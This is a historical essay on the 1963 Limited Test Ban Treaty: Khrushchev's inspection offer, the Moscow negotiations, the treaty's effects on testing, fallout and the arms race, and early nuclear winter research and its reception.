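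Moscow accepted neither version. Pickering later remembered that the Russians "jumped" for the limited one, but the documents support Goodby, who recalled that the Soviets showed no interest in it for a year. The two sides' positions were by then surprisingly close. In November 1961 Moscow had proposed banning tests in the same three places, with each country using its own instruments to check compliance. But it also wanted an indefinite halt to underground tests while experts worked out how to monitor them, and the Americans and British would not accept another unverified halt because of how the last one had ended.

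### Khrushchev's offer and the misunderstanding behind it

In his letter at the end of the missile crisis, Kennedy told Khrushchev that they might make real progress on disarmament "as we step back from danger", and he named a test ban as a priority. Khrushchev had rejected all inspection for a year, but he responded on 19 December 1962 by offering two or three on-site inspections a year and three automatic seismic stations on Soviet soil. These "black boxes" would record tremors without a foreign crew.

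Khrushchev believed he was accepting an American offer, but then learned that Washington wanted eight to ten inspections. According to his letter, Dean had told Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister, on 30 October that two to four would be enough. Dean denied it. He recalled in the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* that he had answered "emphatically no" when the Soviet side asked about two or three inspections. He had added that if Moscow accepted obligatory inspection in principle, it would find the Americans reasonable. No American record of the conversation exists, though Dean's interpreter supported him. Kuznetsov may have heard "reasonable" as a hint that a low number would do, or he may have reported what his superiors wanted to hear.

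Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), his reply of 28 December, warmly welcomed the principle. American and Soviet diplomats met in New York in January, and the British soon joined them. William Foster, the head of the disarmament agency, had authority to accept five inspections, but he first wanted to know what the inspectors could do, since a few thorough visits might be worth more than many restricted ones. The Soviet diplomats insisted on two or three and would not discuss procedure until the Americans accepted that number. They were more willing to discuss the black boxes. Goodby took a *National Geographic* map to the Soviet mission and marked where he wanted the boxes.

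Without the misunderstanding, Khrushchev might have felt less cheated, but there would probably still have been no complete ban. Goodby and most of his colleagues doubted that the Senate would approve a treaty with only three inspections, and the Joint Chiefs were sceptical of the whole idea. Khrushchev's dislike of foreign inspectors had also grown. A few months earlier the KGB had caught Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet military intelligence officer who was passing secrets to the Americans and British. In March 1963 Khrushchev told the British ambassador that he would not add a single inspection, and that Western scientists who asked for them were trying to bring in spies.

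Better instruments soon made the gap between three and seven inspections much less important technically. In 1965 the American disarmament agency calculated that three inspections a year would now reveal as much as seven would have in 1963, but by then Khrushchev's offer no longer stood.

### From American University to Moscow

In the spring of 1963 neither side was working towards a partial ban. On 15 April Kennedy and Macmillan wrote jointly to Khrushchev, recalling that both of them had promised in October to renew their efforts on disarmament, according to the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). Later that month officials told reporters that Khrushchev had received a new plan for settling the inspection question, as the New Zealand newspaper The Press reported in *Proposal To Khrushchev On Nuclear Test Ban* (1963). The plan failed, but the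 correspondence produced an agreement to send senior American and British envoys to Moscow.

Kennedy announced their visit on 10 June in a speech at American University in Washington. He asked Americans to re-examine their attitudes to peace and to the Soviet Union, and said the United States would not test in the atmosphere as long as other countries didn't either. Norman Cousins, a magazine editor, influenced the speech and supplied some of its language. He had been meeting Khrushchev privately to help the two governments get past their dispute over inspections. Khrushchev called the speech the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt".

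On 2 July, in East Berlin, Khrushchev said that the West was using inspection as a cover for espionage. He proposed a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and no longer asked for a ban on underground tests. He also called for a non-aggression pact between NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led military alliance, and American officials could not tell whether he would insist on it.

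Averell Harriman, a former ambassador to Moscow, and Lord Hailsham, a British minister, met Khrushchev on 15 July. They began by asking for a complete ban, mainly to show that they preferred one. Khrushchev withdrew his offer of inspections, and when they suggested safeguards against spying, he compared them to a cat promising not to eat mice. But he confirmed that he would accept the partial ban, which settled the main question on the first day.

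The details took a little over a week. Harriman and Hailsham avoided the non-aggression pact by saying that they had to consult their allies, and the final communiqué only mentioned it. The Americans gave up a clause that would have allowed nuclear explosions for civil engineering, which the Atomic Energy Commission hoped to use to dig canals. The hardest argument was over withdrawal. Washington wanted to be free to leave if China began testing, and the Senate would not approve a treaty without a withdrawal clause. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, refused to mention nuclear explosions in the clause, perhaps because it would look as though Moscow had promised to restrain China. The negotiators agreed that a country could withdraw if "extraordinary events" related to the subject of the treaty endangered its supreme interests. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists,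 and Politicians*, an early history of the talks, record that the negotiators initialled the text on 25 July. The three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

### What the treaty banned

The Limited Test Ban Treaty prohibited nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, as well as any underground explosion that would spread radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country responsible. The treaty had no expiry date, and other countries could join.

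The treaty contained no inspections and set up no monitoring organisation. Each government relied on its own instruments, which were good enough for the tests the treaty banned. When the Soviet Union broke the moratorium in September 1961, American analysts used acoustic sensors to identify the first explosion almost immediately, and could estimate its power before data arrived from the other sensors. Nobody could do the same for a small underground explosion, so the negotiators did not ban underground tests. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, had pointed out to Kennedy in July 1962 that the United States would have to worry about Soviet cheating underground if all tests were banned, but could simply test underground itself if only atmospheric tests were.

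This solution also made it easier to win the military's support for the treaty. The Joint Chiefs backed it in August 1963 on four conditions: an aggressive programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing, and better monitoring of other countries. Carl Kaysen, a Kennedy adviser, later said that they had charged a "high price". Kennedy accepted the conditions because the chiefs' opposition would have defeated the treaty in the Senate, where he needed two-thirds of the votes. Edward Teller, the physicist who had led the weapons laboratory at Livermore, and Republicans on the far right attacked the treaty. But it was popular with the public, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September.

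### Why Khrushchev changed his answer

The technical solution made the treaty possible but does not explain why it was signed in 1963. Eisenhower had proposed an atmospheric ban in 1959, and Kennedy had done so in 1961 and 1962. Because the United States had already offered such a ban, the timing depended on Moscow, where several things changed between August 1962 and July 1963.

Fear of fallout had been growing since 1954, and the huge tests of 1961 and 1962 made it worse. That fear explains a good deal about what the treaty covered and why it was so popular in the United States. Both governments also cared how they looked to the rest of the world. In Moscow, Khrushchev told the envoys that a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water would satisfy world opinion. But he had exploded the 50-megaton bomb in 1961 after the UN General Assembly asked him not to. Public alarm was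 no weaker in August 1962 than in the following summer, so it does not explain on its own why Khrushchev changed his mind.

The end of the test series fits the dates better. When the Americans and British presented their two drafts on 27 August 1962, Soviet designers were in the middle of a series of atmospheric tests that ran until late December, and a ban would have interrupted it. By July 1963 they had finished and had results to study. The Americans were in a similar position. At the end of 1961 their experts had warned that the Soviet Union could gain an overall advantage in two or three years if the United States did not test in the atmosphere, and the United States had since run such tests. The 1958 moratorium also began just after a rush of tests. Governments find it easier to stop testing when they have recently got what they wanted from it, and on this evidence this probably mattered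 a lot. It does not explain why they made the pause permanent, since either side could have started another series in 1964.

Both governments also hoped to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. In March 1963 Kennedy said publicly that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s. China worried him most. His advisers considered joint military action with the Soviet Union against the Chinese programme, and he instructed Harriman to sound out Khrushchev, who did not respond. Soviet leaders worried more about West Germany, and they particularly disliked an American plan for a nuclear fleet run jointly by NATO countries. *The nuclear revolution, social dissent, and the evolution of détente* (Wenger and Suri, 2000) argues that historians have given too much weight to the nuclear stalemate between the superpowers and too little to their problems with allies. It traces Khrushchev's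 threats over Berlin and Cuba partly to fear of a nuclear-armed West Germany.

However, a partial ban was poorly suited to slowing the spread of nuclear weapons. *The Test Ban Challenge* (Burr, 2010) reproduces two papers in which McNamara estimated how much test bans would slow that spread. A complete ban would hinder newcomers, because a country could not be sure that a bomb it had never tested would work. McNamara expected an atmospheric ban to have a "more limited" effect. Some of Kennedy's advisers still thought it worth trying. West Germany signed, but China refused, and so did France, even after Kennedy hinted at technical help that would make its atmospheric tests unnecessary. The wish to hinder other countries explains why Kennedy wanted some kind of test ban better than it explains why both sides settled for a partial one.

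Apart from the finished tests, the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing best explains why the Soviets agreed when they did. The two Communist governments had been drifting apart for years, and China, which was preparing its first test, saw the negotiations as directed against it. As long as Khrushchev hoped to mend the alliance, a treaty with the Americans would make that harder. Once he gave up that hope, the treaty would isolate China as a country that refused to stop poisoning the air. Harriman thought this was Khrushchev's purpose. At a reception during the Moscow talks, Gromyko's wife told the American ambassador that the treaty would help call China to account when it tested its first bomb.

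A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow that July, and its talks with Soviet leaders went very badly. Khrushchev had made his offer in East Berlin three days before the talks opened, so the test ban did not depend on their outcome, or at least not entirely, though some Western officials had expected it to. Khrushchev may have already expected the talks to fail.

The remaining explanation is the missile crisis, which Burr and Montford think made both sides keener on a test ban. The leaders' letters support this view. In his reply of 28 December 1962, Kennedy wrote that perhaps only those responsible for nuclear weapons "fully realize the awful devastation their use would bring". Two days later Khrushchev and Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, sent him a New Year message that recalled the danger compromise had averted that year and called for energetic efforts on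 problems that might cause new crises (*Message From Chairmen Khrushchev and Brezhnev to President Kennedy*, 1962). Such statements are easy for politicians to make. Khrushchev's offer of inspections is stronger evidence, because he hated inspection and had spent the previous year refusing it.

But the offer was aimed at a complete ban, and Khrushchev kept rejecting a partial one until late spring, more than six months after the crisis. If fear alone had decided the matter, he could have accepted the Western draft in November 1962, since it had already been proposed and required no inspectors.

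### A trial of small concessions?

Another explanation focuses on how the leaders dealt with each other. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), the American psychologist Charles Osgood set out a strategy he called GRIT, for graduated reciprocation in tension-reduction. Osgood thought that rivals in an arms race interpret each other's behaviour in the worst way, so they dismiss each other's proposals as tricks and negotiations fail before they reach the substance. One side could break this pattern by acting first.

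Osgood advised a government to announce a small concession in advance, explain that it belongs to a wider effort to reduce tension, and carry it out on schedule whether or not the rival has promised anything. The government should invite the rival to respond but let it choose how. The concession should be easy to check and should not weaken the government's ability to defend itself or retaliate after a nuclear attack. If the rival reciprocates, the next step can be a little larger. If the rival takes advantage, the government should resist firmly and then go back to offering concessions. Osgood did not ask governments to trust their rivals, and he expected trust to grow, if at all, from a record of kept promises.

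The sociologist Amitai Etzioni argued in *The Kennedy Experiment* (1967) that the events of 1963 were a partial trial of such a strategy. In his account, Kennedy made the first move on 10 June, with a speech that changed his tone toward the Soviet Union and announced a halt to atmospheric tests. Soviet newspapers printed the speech in full, and Soviet engineers stopped jamming American broadcasts of it. Khrushchev announced that the Soviet Union would stop producing strategic bombers. Each side dropped an objection to something the other wanted at the United Nations. The hotline agreement followed on 20 June, then the test ban, and in October Kennedy approved a large sale of wheat to the Soviet Union. Etzioni thought the process slowed in the autumn, as Kennedy became wary of its effect on allies and voters, and ended with Kennedy's death in November.

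Goodby's recollections give this reading some support. He thought Khrushchev felt burned by the affair of the three inspections, and that a public promise from the president reassured him that he was dealing with someone who could speak for the American government. That reassurance would have mattered after the confusion over Dean. The halt was also well designed by Osgood's standards, because the Soviets could verify it with their own instruments, without help from Washington.

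The sequence does not clearly show that the speech caused what followed, however, because several of the supposed responses were already coming. Kennedy, Macmillan and Khrushchev had agreed on the Moscow talks before the speech, and negotiations over the hotline had been under way for months. Etzioni also acknowledged that the two sides gave up little. The United States had just finished a big test series and did not urgently need another, and the Soviet bombers were becoming obsolete. Such gestures can still convey something, but a government will also make them when it merely wants credit for what it was going to do anyway.

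In 1958 the Soviet Union stopped testing on its own, and the United States and Britain followed within months, though neither side had just been through anything like the missile crisis. This suggests that one-sided steps can draw a response without a near-catastrophe. But the resulting moratorium collapsed in the next serious confrontation, which suggests that such steps are fragile unless something more binding follows. In 1963 the diplomats had a treaty ready to replace Kennedy's gesture eight weeks after he made it.

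### What the crisis added

The idea of a partial ban, its text and the technical reasoning behind it all existed by August 1962, before the missile crisis. The crisis did not resolve the inspection dispute, which ended only because both sides gave up on a complete ban.

The Cuban missile crisis probably helped mainly by making both leaders want an agreement, without much regard to which. That would also explain why a crisis over missiles led to a treaty on testing. After October, Kennedy and Khrushchev wanted to show that they could settle something, and the test ban was the most advanced proposal they had. Four years of failed talks had left them with experienced negotiators, an agreed understanding of what instruments could detect, and a draft. An agreement on missiles would have been harder, and they would have had to start almost from nothing. The crisis also led to the letters, the visits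 by Cousins and the inspection offer, which kept the two governments talking that winter while the formal negotiations went badly.

What would have happened without the missile crisis depends on what we imagine in its place. If Khrushchev had never sent missiles to Cuba, the Soviet test series would still have ended in December 1962, the quarrel with China would still have worsened, and people would still have been angry about fallout. These were strong reasons for a partial ban, and the Western offer would have remained open. But the dispute over Berlin, which had already destroyed one moratorium, might have flared up again. Kennedy would have had a weaker case for overruling his military advisers, and Khrushchev would have had less reason to risk being accused of weakness.

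Without the crisis, a treaty in the summer of 1963 therefore looks unlikely. A similar treaty within the next few years seems somewhat more likely than not, but the chance could easily have been lost. Kennedy was assassinated in November 1963. In October 1964 Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power, and in the same week China exploded its first bomb, which would have given both militaries a new argument for continuing to test. Even if the crisis brought the agreement forward by only a year or two, that may have mattered, because Kennedy and Khrushchev could not have made it much later.

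## Did the 1963 agreements slow the arms race?

The 1963 agreements hardly slowed the buildup of weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union kept testing underground after August 1963, and within ten years the Soviet Union had more long-range missiles than the United States. The hotline agreement didn't limit weapons. The test ban did end the two countries' atmospheric nuclear tests, and with them most of the fallout that had made so many people want a treaty.

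### Tests, warheads and fallout

The test counts below follow lists that both governments later published. The warhead figures are Norris and Kristensen's estimates.

| | 1962 | 1965 | 1970 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American tests | 96 | 38 | 39 |
| Soviet tests | 79 | 14 | 16 |
| American warheads | 27,387 | 31,982 | 26,662 |
| Soviet warheads | 3,322 | 6,129 | 11,643 |

The United States and the Soviet Union carried out over twice as many nuclear tests after the 1963 treaty as before it. The National Security Archive (2013) counts 331 American and 221 Soviet tests before the treaty, and the two countries set off about 1,200 more afterward. The Archive calls all the earlier tests atmospheric, though the American figure seems to include underground ones. The apparent steep fall in testing after 1962 is misleading because both sides were catching up that year after the moratorium. Between 1953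 and 1958 the three nuclear powers averaged about 38 atmospheric tests a year, while in 1970 the two superpowers alone carried out 55 underground.

The ban required a bigger change from the Soviet Union than from the United States. More than half of the American tests in 1962 were already underground, but Soviet designers had tested almost entirely in the atmosphere and had to learn a new method. That may be why Soviet testing fell further and recovered slowly.

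Fallout did decline. Parents had worried most about strontium-90 in children's milk (The Foreign Service Journal, 2020). The amount settling on the northern hemisphere peaked in 1963, as debris from the last big test series came down, and fell by about 90% over the next four years. It had also fallen during the 1958–61 moratorium, but climbed to a new peak after testing resumed. The treaty helped by preventing another such rebound.

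France and China, which had refused to sign the test-ban treaty, kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. When American diplomats complained in 1976 that fallout from a Chinese test had reached the United States, a Chinese official replied that the United States had "no credentials to raise this question". Both France and China found it hard to move their tests underground. The State Department estimated that moving would add $15 million to $20 million to the cost of France's programme, and in 1980 a Chinese official said that his government would stop atmospheric tests sooner if the Americans helped it to test underground. President Gerald Ford had approved such help for France in 1975, partly to keep it from resuming atmospheric tests.

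### What the Joint Chiefs got in return

The Joint Chiefs backed the treaty on four conditions, one of which was that the United States stay ready to resume atmospheric tests. To meet it, the Atomic Energy Commission and its successors kept ships, aircraft, laboratories and a dedicated staff ready in Nevada, in Hawaii and on Johnston Island in the Pacific. The United States never resumed atmospheric testing, and Congress ended the programme in 1993. Burr and Montford put the total cost of this condition alone at $1.6 billion to $3 billion.

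The chiefs thought the Soviet Union was ahead in testing very large weapons, and they feared that "euphoria" would weaken the public's resolve. But they saw reason to accept the treaty because they expected it to deepen the quarrel between Moscow and Beijing. McNamara thought it would preserve an American lead, and he told the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, that it would leave the United States with nuclear technology the Soviets could never obtain.

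The treaty barred the United States from testing in the atmosphere, but the Pentagon still learned from such explosions by collecting data on French tests in the Pacific in the early 1970s. In 1973 it planned to send helicopters to transmit radar signals through a mushroom cloud, to help design missile defences. State Department officials objected that this came close to taking part in the tests, and the treaty forbade that. Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had overruled them the year before, and the new plan also went ahead.

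Critics concluded that the treaty had helped the military. An essay in The New York Review of Books called it a "bonanza" for the armed forces and their suppliers, and argued that intensified underground testing had perfected missile defences and MIRVs, multiple warheads that one missile can send to separate targets. The treaty did not stop this work, but it is harder to argue that the treaty caused it, because without a treaty the designers could have tested the same weapons underground and in the air. Only a complete ban would have stopped them, and none was available in 1963.

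The treaty may have made a complete ban harder to get later. Kimball and Boese argue that by removing the most visible and offensive part of the arms race, it unexpectedly weakened public pressure for further limits. The promises to the chiefs also kept a large testing establishment at work, and it had its own reasons to continue. In 1973 John Foster, the Pentagon's head of research, warned that weapons scientists might lose interest and leave if testing ended. When Moscow proposed a complete ban early in 1974, President Richard Nixon and Kissinger rejected it. The two sides settled for a limit of 150 kilotons on underground tests, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb, and the United States did not ratify that agreement until 1990.

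### The other lesson of Cuba

Many Soviet officials instead concluded from the crisis of October 1962 that they had been forced to retreat because they were weaker, and that they needed to catch up.

The usual evidence is a remark by Vasily Kuznetsov, the Soviet deputy foreign minister. In the best-known version, he told the American negotiator John McCloy soon after the crisis that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviet Union again. Soviet documents described by the Wilson Center confirm that the two men negotiated over the settlement, but that doesn't establish what Kuznetsov said. There is better support for a similar remark to his colleagues. In Time's *Breaking with Moscow*, from the memoirs of Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who later defected, Shevchenko recalls the usually calm Kuznetsov saying that Moscow would "never tolerate such humiliation" again.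 Shevchenko adds that the military won the argument for more and better long-range weapons, and that somebody would say "Remember Cuba?" whenever anyone objected.

Shevchenko worked in the Foreign Ministry and knew Kuznetsov, but he published his account more than twenty years after the crisis and was not one of the people who decided how many missiles to build. His account is good evidence of how officials justified the build-up, but weaker evidence that they would have built much less without the crisis.

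The Soviet missile build-up was large. In 1962 the Soviet Union had only a few dozen missiles that could reach the United States from Soviet territory, and in 1972 it accepted a ceiling of 2,347. The American total had stopped growing in 1967, at 1,710. But Khrushchev had sent missiles to Cuba partly because he was already short of long-range ones, and Soviet engineers had begun work on some of their replacements before the crisis. The United States was also building missiles quickly, which gave Moscow a reason to respond even without the crisis.

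Warhead numbers don't show a sudden change either. Norris and Kristensen estimate that the Soviet stockpile grew by about 860 warheads a year from 1960 to 1962, 940 a year over the next three years, and 1,100 a year in the second half of the decade. These estimates are rough, and such a smooth series could hide a sudden change. Still, they are consistent with a build-up that was already under way and that the crisis made harder to oppose.

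Khrushchev had wanted to spend less on defence. In July 1963 he proposed a freeze on military budgets to Harriman and Hailsham, and the CIA thought he hoped calmer relations in Europe would let him make cuts. But most of the new missiles went into service under his successor, Brezhnev. The crisis therefore strengthened the case for an agreement as well as the case for more weapons, and the treaty let both governments pursue both.

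### Leaks that neither side wanted to publicise

A buried nuclear explosion can crack the ground above it and release radioactive gas and dust, which engineers call venting. The treaty banned "radioactive debris" from crossing borders, but the negotiators never discussed what counted as debris. The Americans counted both gas and particles, while the Soviet government counted only particles.

The dispute began in January 1965, when American aircraft and instruments in the Far East picked up debris from a Soviet test. Secretary of State Rusk raised it with Ambassador Dobrynin and acknowledged that it might have been an accident. Dobrynin answered that no debris had crossed the border. The CIA and the State Department thought the leak broke the treaty, but the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission disagreed.

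The argument was partly public at this stage. Newspapers reported the Soviet denial, and when an American test leaked in April 1966, the Soviet military newspaper *Red Star* denounced it as a "tragic incident". After two more Soviet leaks that year, an American official proposed talks to settle what the treaty meant. Dobrynin said his government would consider it, but asked Washington to stop raising such cases because others could exploit them to undermine the treaty. It is unclear whether the talks took place. From late 1967, newspapers no longer covered the American protests.

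In December 1971 Holsey Handyside, a State Department official, told a British diplomat that there was a "gentlemen's agreement against publicizing venting incidents". He may have meant a habit that suited both sides, since no written agreement is known. He said that Washington still protested privately to have a record for Congress, to encourage better Soviet practice and to answer any Soviet propaganda. It also wanted to avoid adding to opposition to "all nuclear testing".

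The silence kept a technical quarrel from growing into an accusation of bad faith that might have wrecked the treaty, but it did little to reduce the leaks. In December 1970 an American test called Baneberry threw a radioactive cloud 8,000 feet into the air, contaminated a camp where hundreds of people worked and sent particles into Canada. The leak made front-page news, and the United States stopped underground testing for six months and spent heavily on containing later explosions. The Soviet government faced no comparable pressure at home, and in 1974 American officials complained that Soviet tests were still venting "regularly year after year". Publicity seems to have changed American behaviour more than a decade of discreet notes changed Soviet behaviour. Washington did not acknowledge its secret protests until May 1986, after the Chernobyl nuclear accident.

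### The limits that followed

The limit most closely connected to the summer of 1963 came that October, when the UN General Assembly called on all countries not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Both superpowers had already said they did not intend to. The test ban had just shown that they could agree, and they gave up little by supporting the resolution. It included no inspections, and the commitment became binding only when a treaty on outer space adopted it in 1967.

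In April 1964 President Lyndon Johnson and Khrushchev announced on the same day that they would cut back planned production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that make a nuclear explosion possible. Neither signed a treaty or accepted inspectors. This resembled the matching steps of 1963, and that year's better relations probably made it easier. But the United States already had more of this material than it expected to need, so it had good reason to cut production anyway.

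The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was much more important, but less closely connected to 1963. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and those that had them promised to negotiate towards disarmament. *The Nuclear Club*, a history of these agreements, treats it, the test ban and a Latin American treaty as parts of one set of rules. Ifft notes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that the 1963 and 1968 treaties both contain a promise to end all nuclear testing. American disarmament officials had predicted in February 1963 that a test ban would improve the chances of stopping the spread of nuclear weapons by other means.

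But the same officials expected a test ban to put pressure on France and China to stop testing early, and it didn't. The main obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty was the American plan for a nuclear fleet shared with NATO allies, which the 1963 agreements left untouched. China's first test, in October 1964, made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent problem. The test ban probably gave the treaty's negotiators little more than a precedent.

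### Was 1963 a missed opportunity?

In *The 1963 nuclear test ban treaty*, the historian Vojtech Mastny (2008) asks whether the treaty was a missed opportunity for détente, a lasting relaxation of tension between the two blocs. The case that it was starts with Khrushchev, who still wanted the non-aggression pact that Harriman and Hailsham had put off. On 26 July 1963, the day after the negotiators finished, he warned that the treaty "does not mean an end of the arms race" and could not by itself avert war (*Khrushchev sees possible end to cold war*). If he was sincere, the West accepted the part of his programme it liked and let the rest go, a year before he lost power.

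But a non-aggression pact would have hurt West Germany, an American ally. Time's *Cold War* explained at the time that the pact would amount to formal recognition of Europe's existing borders. West Germany feared that even the test ban would raise East Germany's standing and make reunification less likely, and Adenauer was already bitter that Washington had not consulted him. By agreeing to the pact, Kennedy would have risked a serious split in NATO and a fight in the Senate, and it would not have removed any weapons.

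West Germany signed a non-aggression treaty with the Soviet Union in 1970, as part of Chancellor Willy Brandt's policy of improving relations with the East. By then Brezhnev had a hostile China on his border, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decade of Détente* notes that calmer relations in Europe helped him move troops there. This suggests that the idea was workable, but only once West Germany wanted it, which it did not under Adenauer. The 1963 test ban treaty was probably also the most that could be achieved on testing, since Khrushchev would no longer accept even one inspection.

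A limit on missiles would have mattered more than either of the 1963 agreements. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed a verified freeze on the number and type of long-range bombers and missiles, but the Soviet government rejected it. A freeze would have required inspectors and kept the Soviet Union in the position of weakness that its officials blamed for the retreat from Cuba.

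## What did nuclear winter research find, and what did governments do with it?

Nuclear winter researchers found that smoke from cities burning in a nuclear war could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests far from the fighting. Scientists published the first estimates in 1982 and 1983, and they still disagree about how severe the cooling would be. The American government soon accepted that the effect was possible, but used it to argue for weapons and defences it already wanted. Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in March 1985, later said the research had pushed him to act, though little evidence from the time confirms this.

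### From burning cities to failed harvests

The basic mechanism of nuclear winter was never much disputed. Even the American defence secretary accepted it in outline in a report to Congress, *The Potential Effects of Nuclear War on the Climate* (Weinberger, 1985), though he rejected the conclusions that others drew from it.

A nuclear explosion over a city starts fires through the heat of its fireball and through its blast, which breaks gas pipes, fuel tanks and electrical wiring. The burning city gives off thick black smoke. How long the smoke stays in the air depends largely on how high it rises. Rain washes it out of the lower atmosphere fairly quickly. But if many fires merge into a firestorm, the rising hot air can carry soot into the stratosphere, a dry layer above the weather, where fine particles can stay for months or years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the air around it, which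 can lift the soot higher still.

Over the following weeks, winds spread the soot around the hemisphere. The soot absorbs sunlight that would otherwise warm the ground, so the upper air heats up while the land below grows dark and cold. The oceans hold so much heat that they cool by only a few degrees, which keeps coasts milder than the middle of continents. Changes in the winds may carry soot across the equator, to countries that took no part in the war.

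Crops are sensitive to much smaller changes than these. Carl Sagan, an astronomer and television presenter, did more than anyone to publicise the research. In his *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, he pointed out that the eruption of the Tambora volcano in 1815 cooled the world by only about 1°C, yet Europe and North America had hard freezes the next year. He reported that a fall of 12 to 15°C would end wheat and maize production in the United States even if farmers still had everything they needed. Countries that import their food would go hungry even if their own weather barely changed.

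The atmospheric tests that the two rivals gave up in 1963 had released hundreds of megatons without noticeable cooling. Sagan explained that the explosions were spread across many years and took place over desert, coral and tundra, where there was little to burn.

### The studies of 1982 and 1983

In 1981 the Swedish scientific journal *Ambio* asked the atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen to write about what a nuclear war would do to the ozone layer. He and a colleague, John Birks, also considered fires. Using records of past forest fires, they speculated that a million square kilometres of forest might burn. Later studies put the area much lower, but Crutzen and Birks's article, published in June 1982, alerted other scientists to smoke, an effect of nuclear war that Pentagon experts had never considered.

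Richard Turco, Owen Brian Toon, Thomas Ackerman, James Pollack and Sagan then calculated what the smoke would do to the climate. They had mostly studied dust on Mars, volcanoes and asteroid impacts, and only Turco had worked on the effects of nuclear weapons. They announced their results at a conference in Washington at the end of October 1983 and published them in *Science* that December, in an article usually called TTAPS, after their initials. Turco coined the term "nuclear winter".

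The team first assumed how many warheads would explode, how powerful they would be and what they would hit. From that they estimated how much smoke and dust the war would produce, how much sunlight these would absorb and how far temperatures would fall. Their one-dimensional climate model divided the atmosphere into layers by height but treated every place in the hemisphere as the same. They ran several dozen scenarios, and the table shows three from Sagan's article.

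| Total explosive power | Explosions | Share used on cities and industry | Average daylight in the Northern Hemisphere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 megatons | 10,400 | 20% | A few percent of normal |
| 100 megatons | 1,000 | 100% | A few percent of normal |
| 10,000 megatons, with pessimistic assumptions | 16,160 | 15% | About 0.1% of normal |

The 5,000-megaton war was the team's standard case. In *Science* they reported that wars of several thousand megatons could lower land temperatures by as much as 40°C, to between −15 and −25°C. Daylight would take a year or more to recover fully. Even in the mildest war that Sagan illustrated, temperatures fell by about 10°C, roughly as much as in an ice age, though only temporarily.

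Sagan thought the 100-megaton result was the most striking. The simulated war used less than 1 percent of the explosive power in the world's arsenals, but every warhead hit a city. Daylight fell about as far as in the standard case, though temperatures returned to normal sooner.

The result for this small war depended heavily on how much of the burned material was assumed to become smoke, which nobody had measured for a modern city under nuclear attack. In the standard case, the team assumed that inner-city fires burned 10 grams of material per square centimetre and that 1.1 percent of it rose as smoke, or 1,100 tonnes per square kilometre. For the 100-megaton war, they assumed 3.3 percent. Sagan put the threshold for severe cooling at very roughly 100 million tonnes of smoke. Inner-city fires would have to cover about 30,000 square kilometres to produce that much at the higher rate, and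 about 90,000 at the lower one.

In August 1983, a team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, finished an internal study of a 5,300-megaton war. *Investigating the Climate Impacts of Nuclear War* (Burr, 2024) reports that the team estimated average cooling of 5 to 10°C over northern land and up to 30°C in continental interiors. The team listed many uncertainties but considered its results in "qualitative accord" with those of TTAPS. Edward Teller, the laboratory's founder, attacked the nuclear winter theory in *Nature* with help from its staff, but conceded that he could not rule it out.

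### How cold would it get?

The model was the easiest part of the work to criticise. It had no oceans to keep the land warm, so it overestimated the cooling. It also began with the smoke already spread evenly over the hemisphere, which made temperatures drop too quickly. Sagan acknowledged that a three-dimensional model would be better and cited preliminary estimates that air movements might reduce the cooling by about 30 percent.

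The amount of smoke was harder to settle. Weinberger cited two researchers, R. D. Small and B. W. Bush, who had examined 3,500 hypothetical targets outside cities, allowing for the weather and vegetation in each month. They calculated that wildfires in July would produce only a thirtieth as much smoke as TTAPS had assumed, and wildfires in January almost 300 times less. The discrepancy was serious, but the study gave Congress no information about smoke from burning cities because it covered only wildfires.

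The National Research Council, which advises the American government on science, reviewed the evidence with Pentagon funding and reported in December 1984. Its committee found a "clear possibility" of severe effects over much of the northern temperate zone, unless some uncertain quantities were near the mild end of their ranges or scientists had overlooked something that would reduce the damage. It said that scientists did not then know enough to make a detailed forecast.

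In Moscow, Vladimir Aleksandrov and Georgiy Stenchikov used a model of the global atmosphere and got results similar to those of TTAPS. Sagan welcomed the Soviet work as independent confirmation. Weinberger objected that they had adapted an obsolete American model and taken their smoke figures from the worst cases in others' studies. If he was right, their work could help show whether winds and oceans would prevent the cooling, but not whether a nuclear war would produce enough smoke to cause it.

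By 1986 better models were giving milder results. Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, climate scientists at the National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado, published *Nuclear Winter Reappraised* in *Foreign Affairs*. They used a three-dimensional model, in which the oceans moderated the cooling and rain removed some of the smoke. They described something closer to a nuclear autumn and found no plausible threshold at which the climate would suddenly turn disastrous. Thompson said in a television report that December that nothing in the simulations made him think human extinction was a real possibility. The clip appears in a Retro Report documentary, in which Michael MacCracken, one of the Livermore scientists, says that his global models also produced weaker effects than Sagan's, though still large ones.

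These milder results could still mean famine. Cooling of 12 to 15°C, less than half the original estimate, may be enough to end American grain production. In 1988 an American government committee reviewed an international study of how nuclear war would affect farming and concluded that the study had, if anything, understated the damage. The TTAPS team wrote in 1990 that later work had confirmed the basic physics, but that the ignition of fires and the production of smoke remained uncertain.

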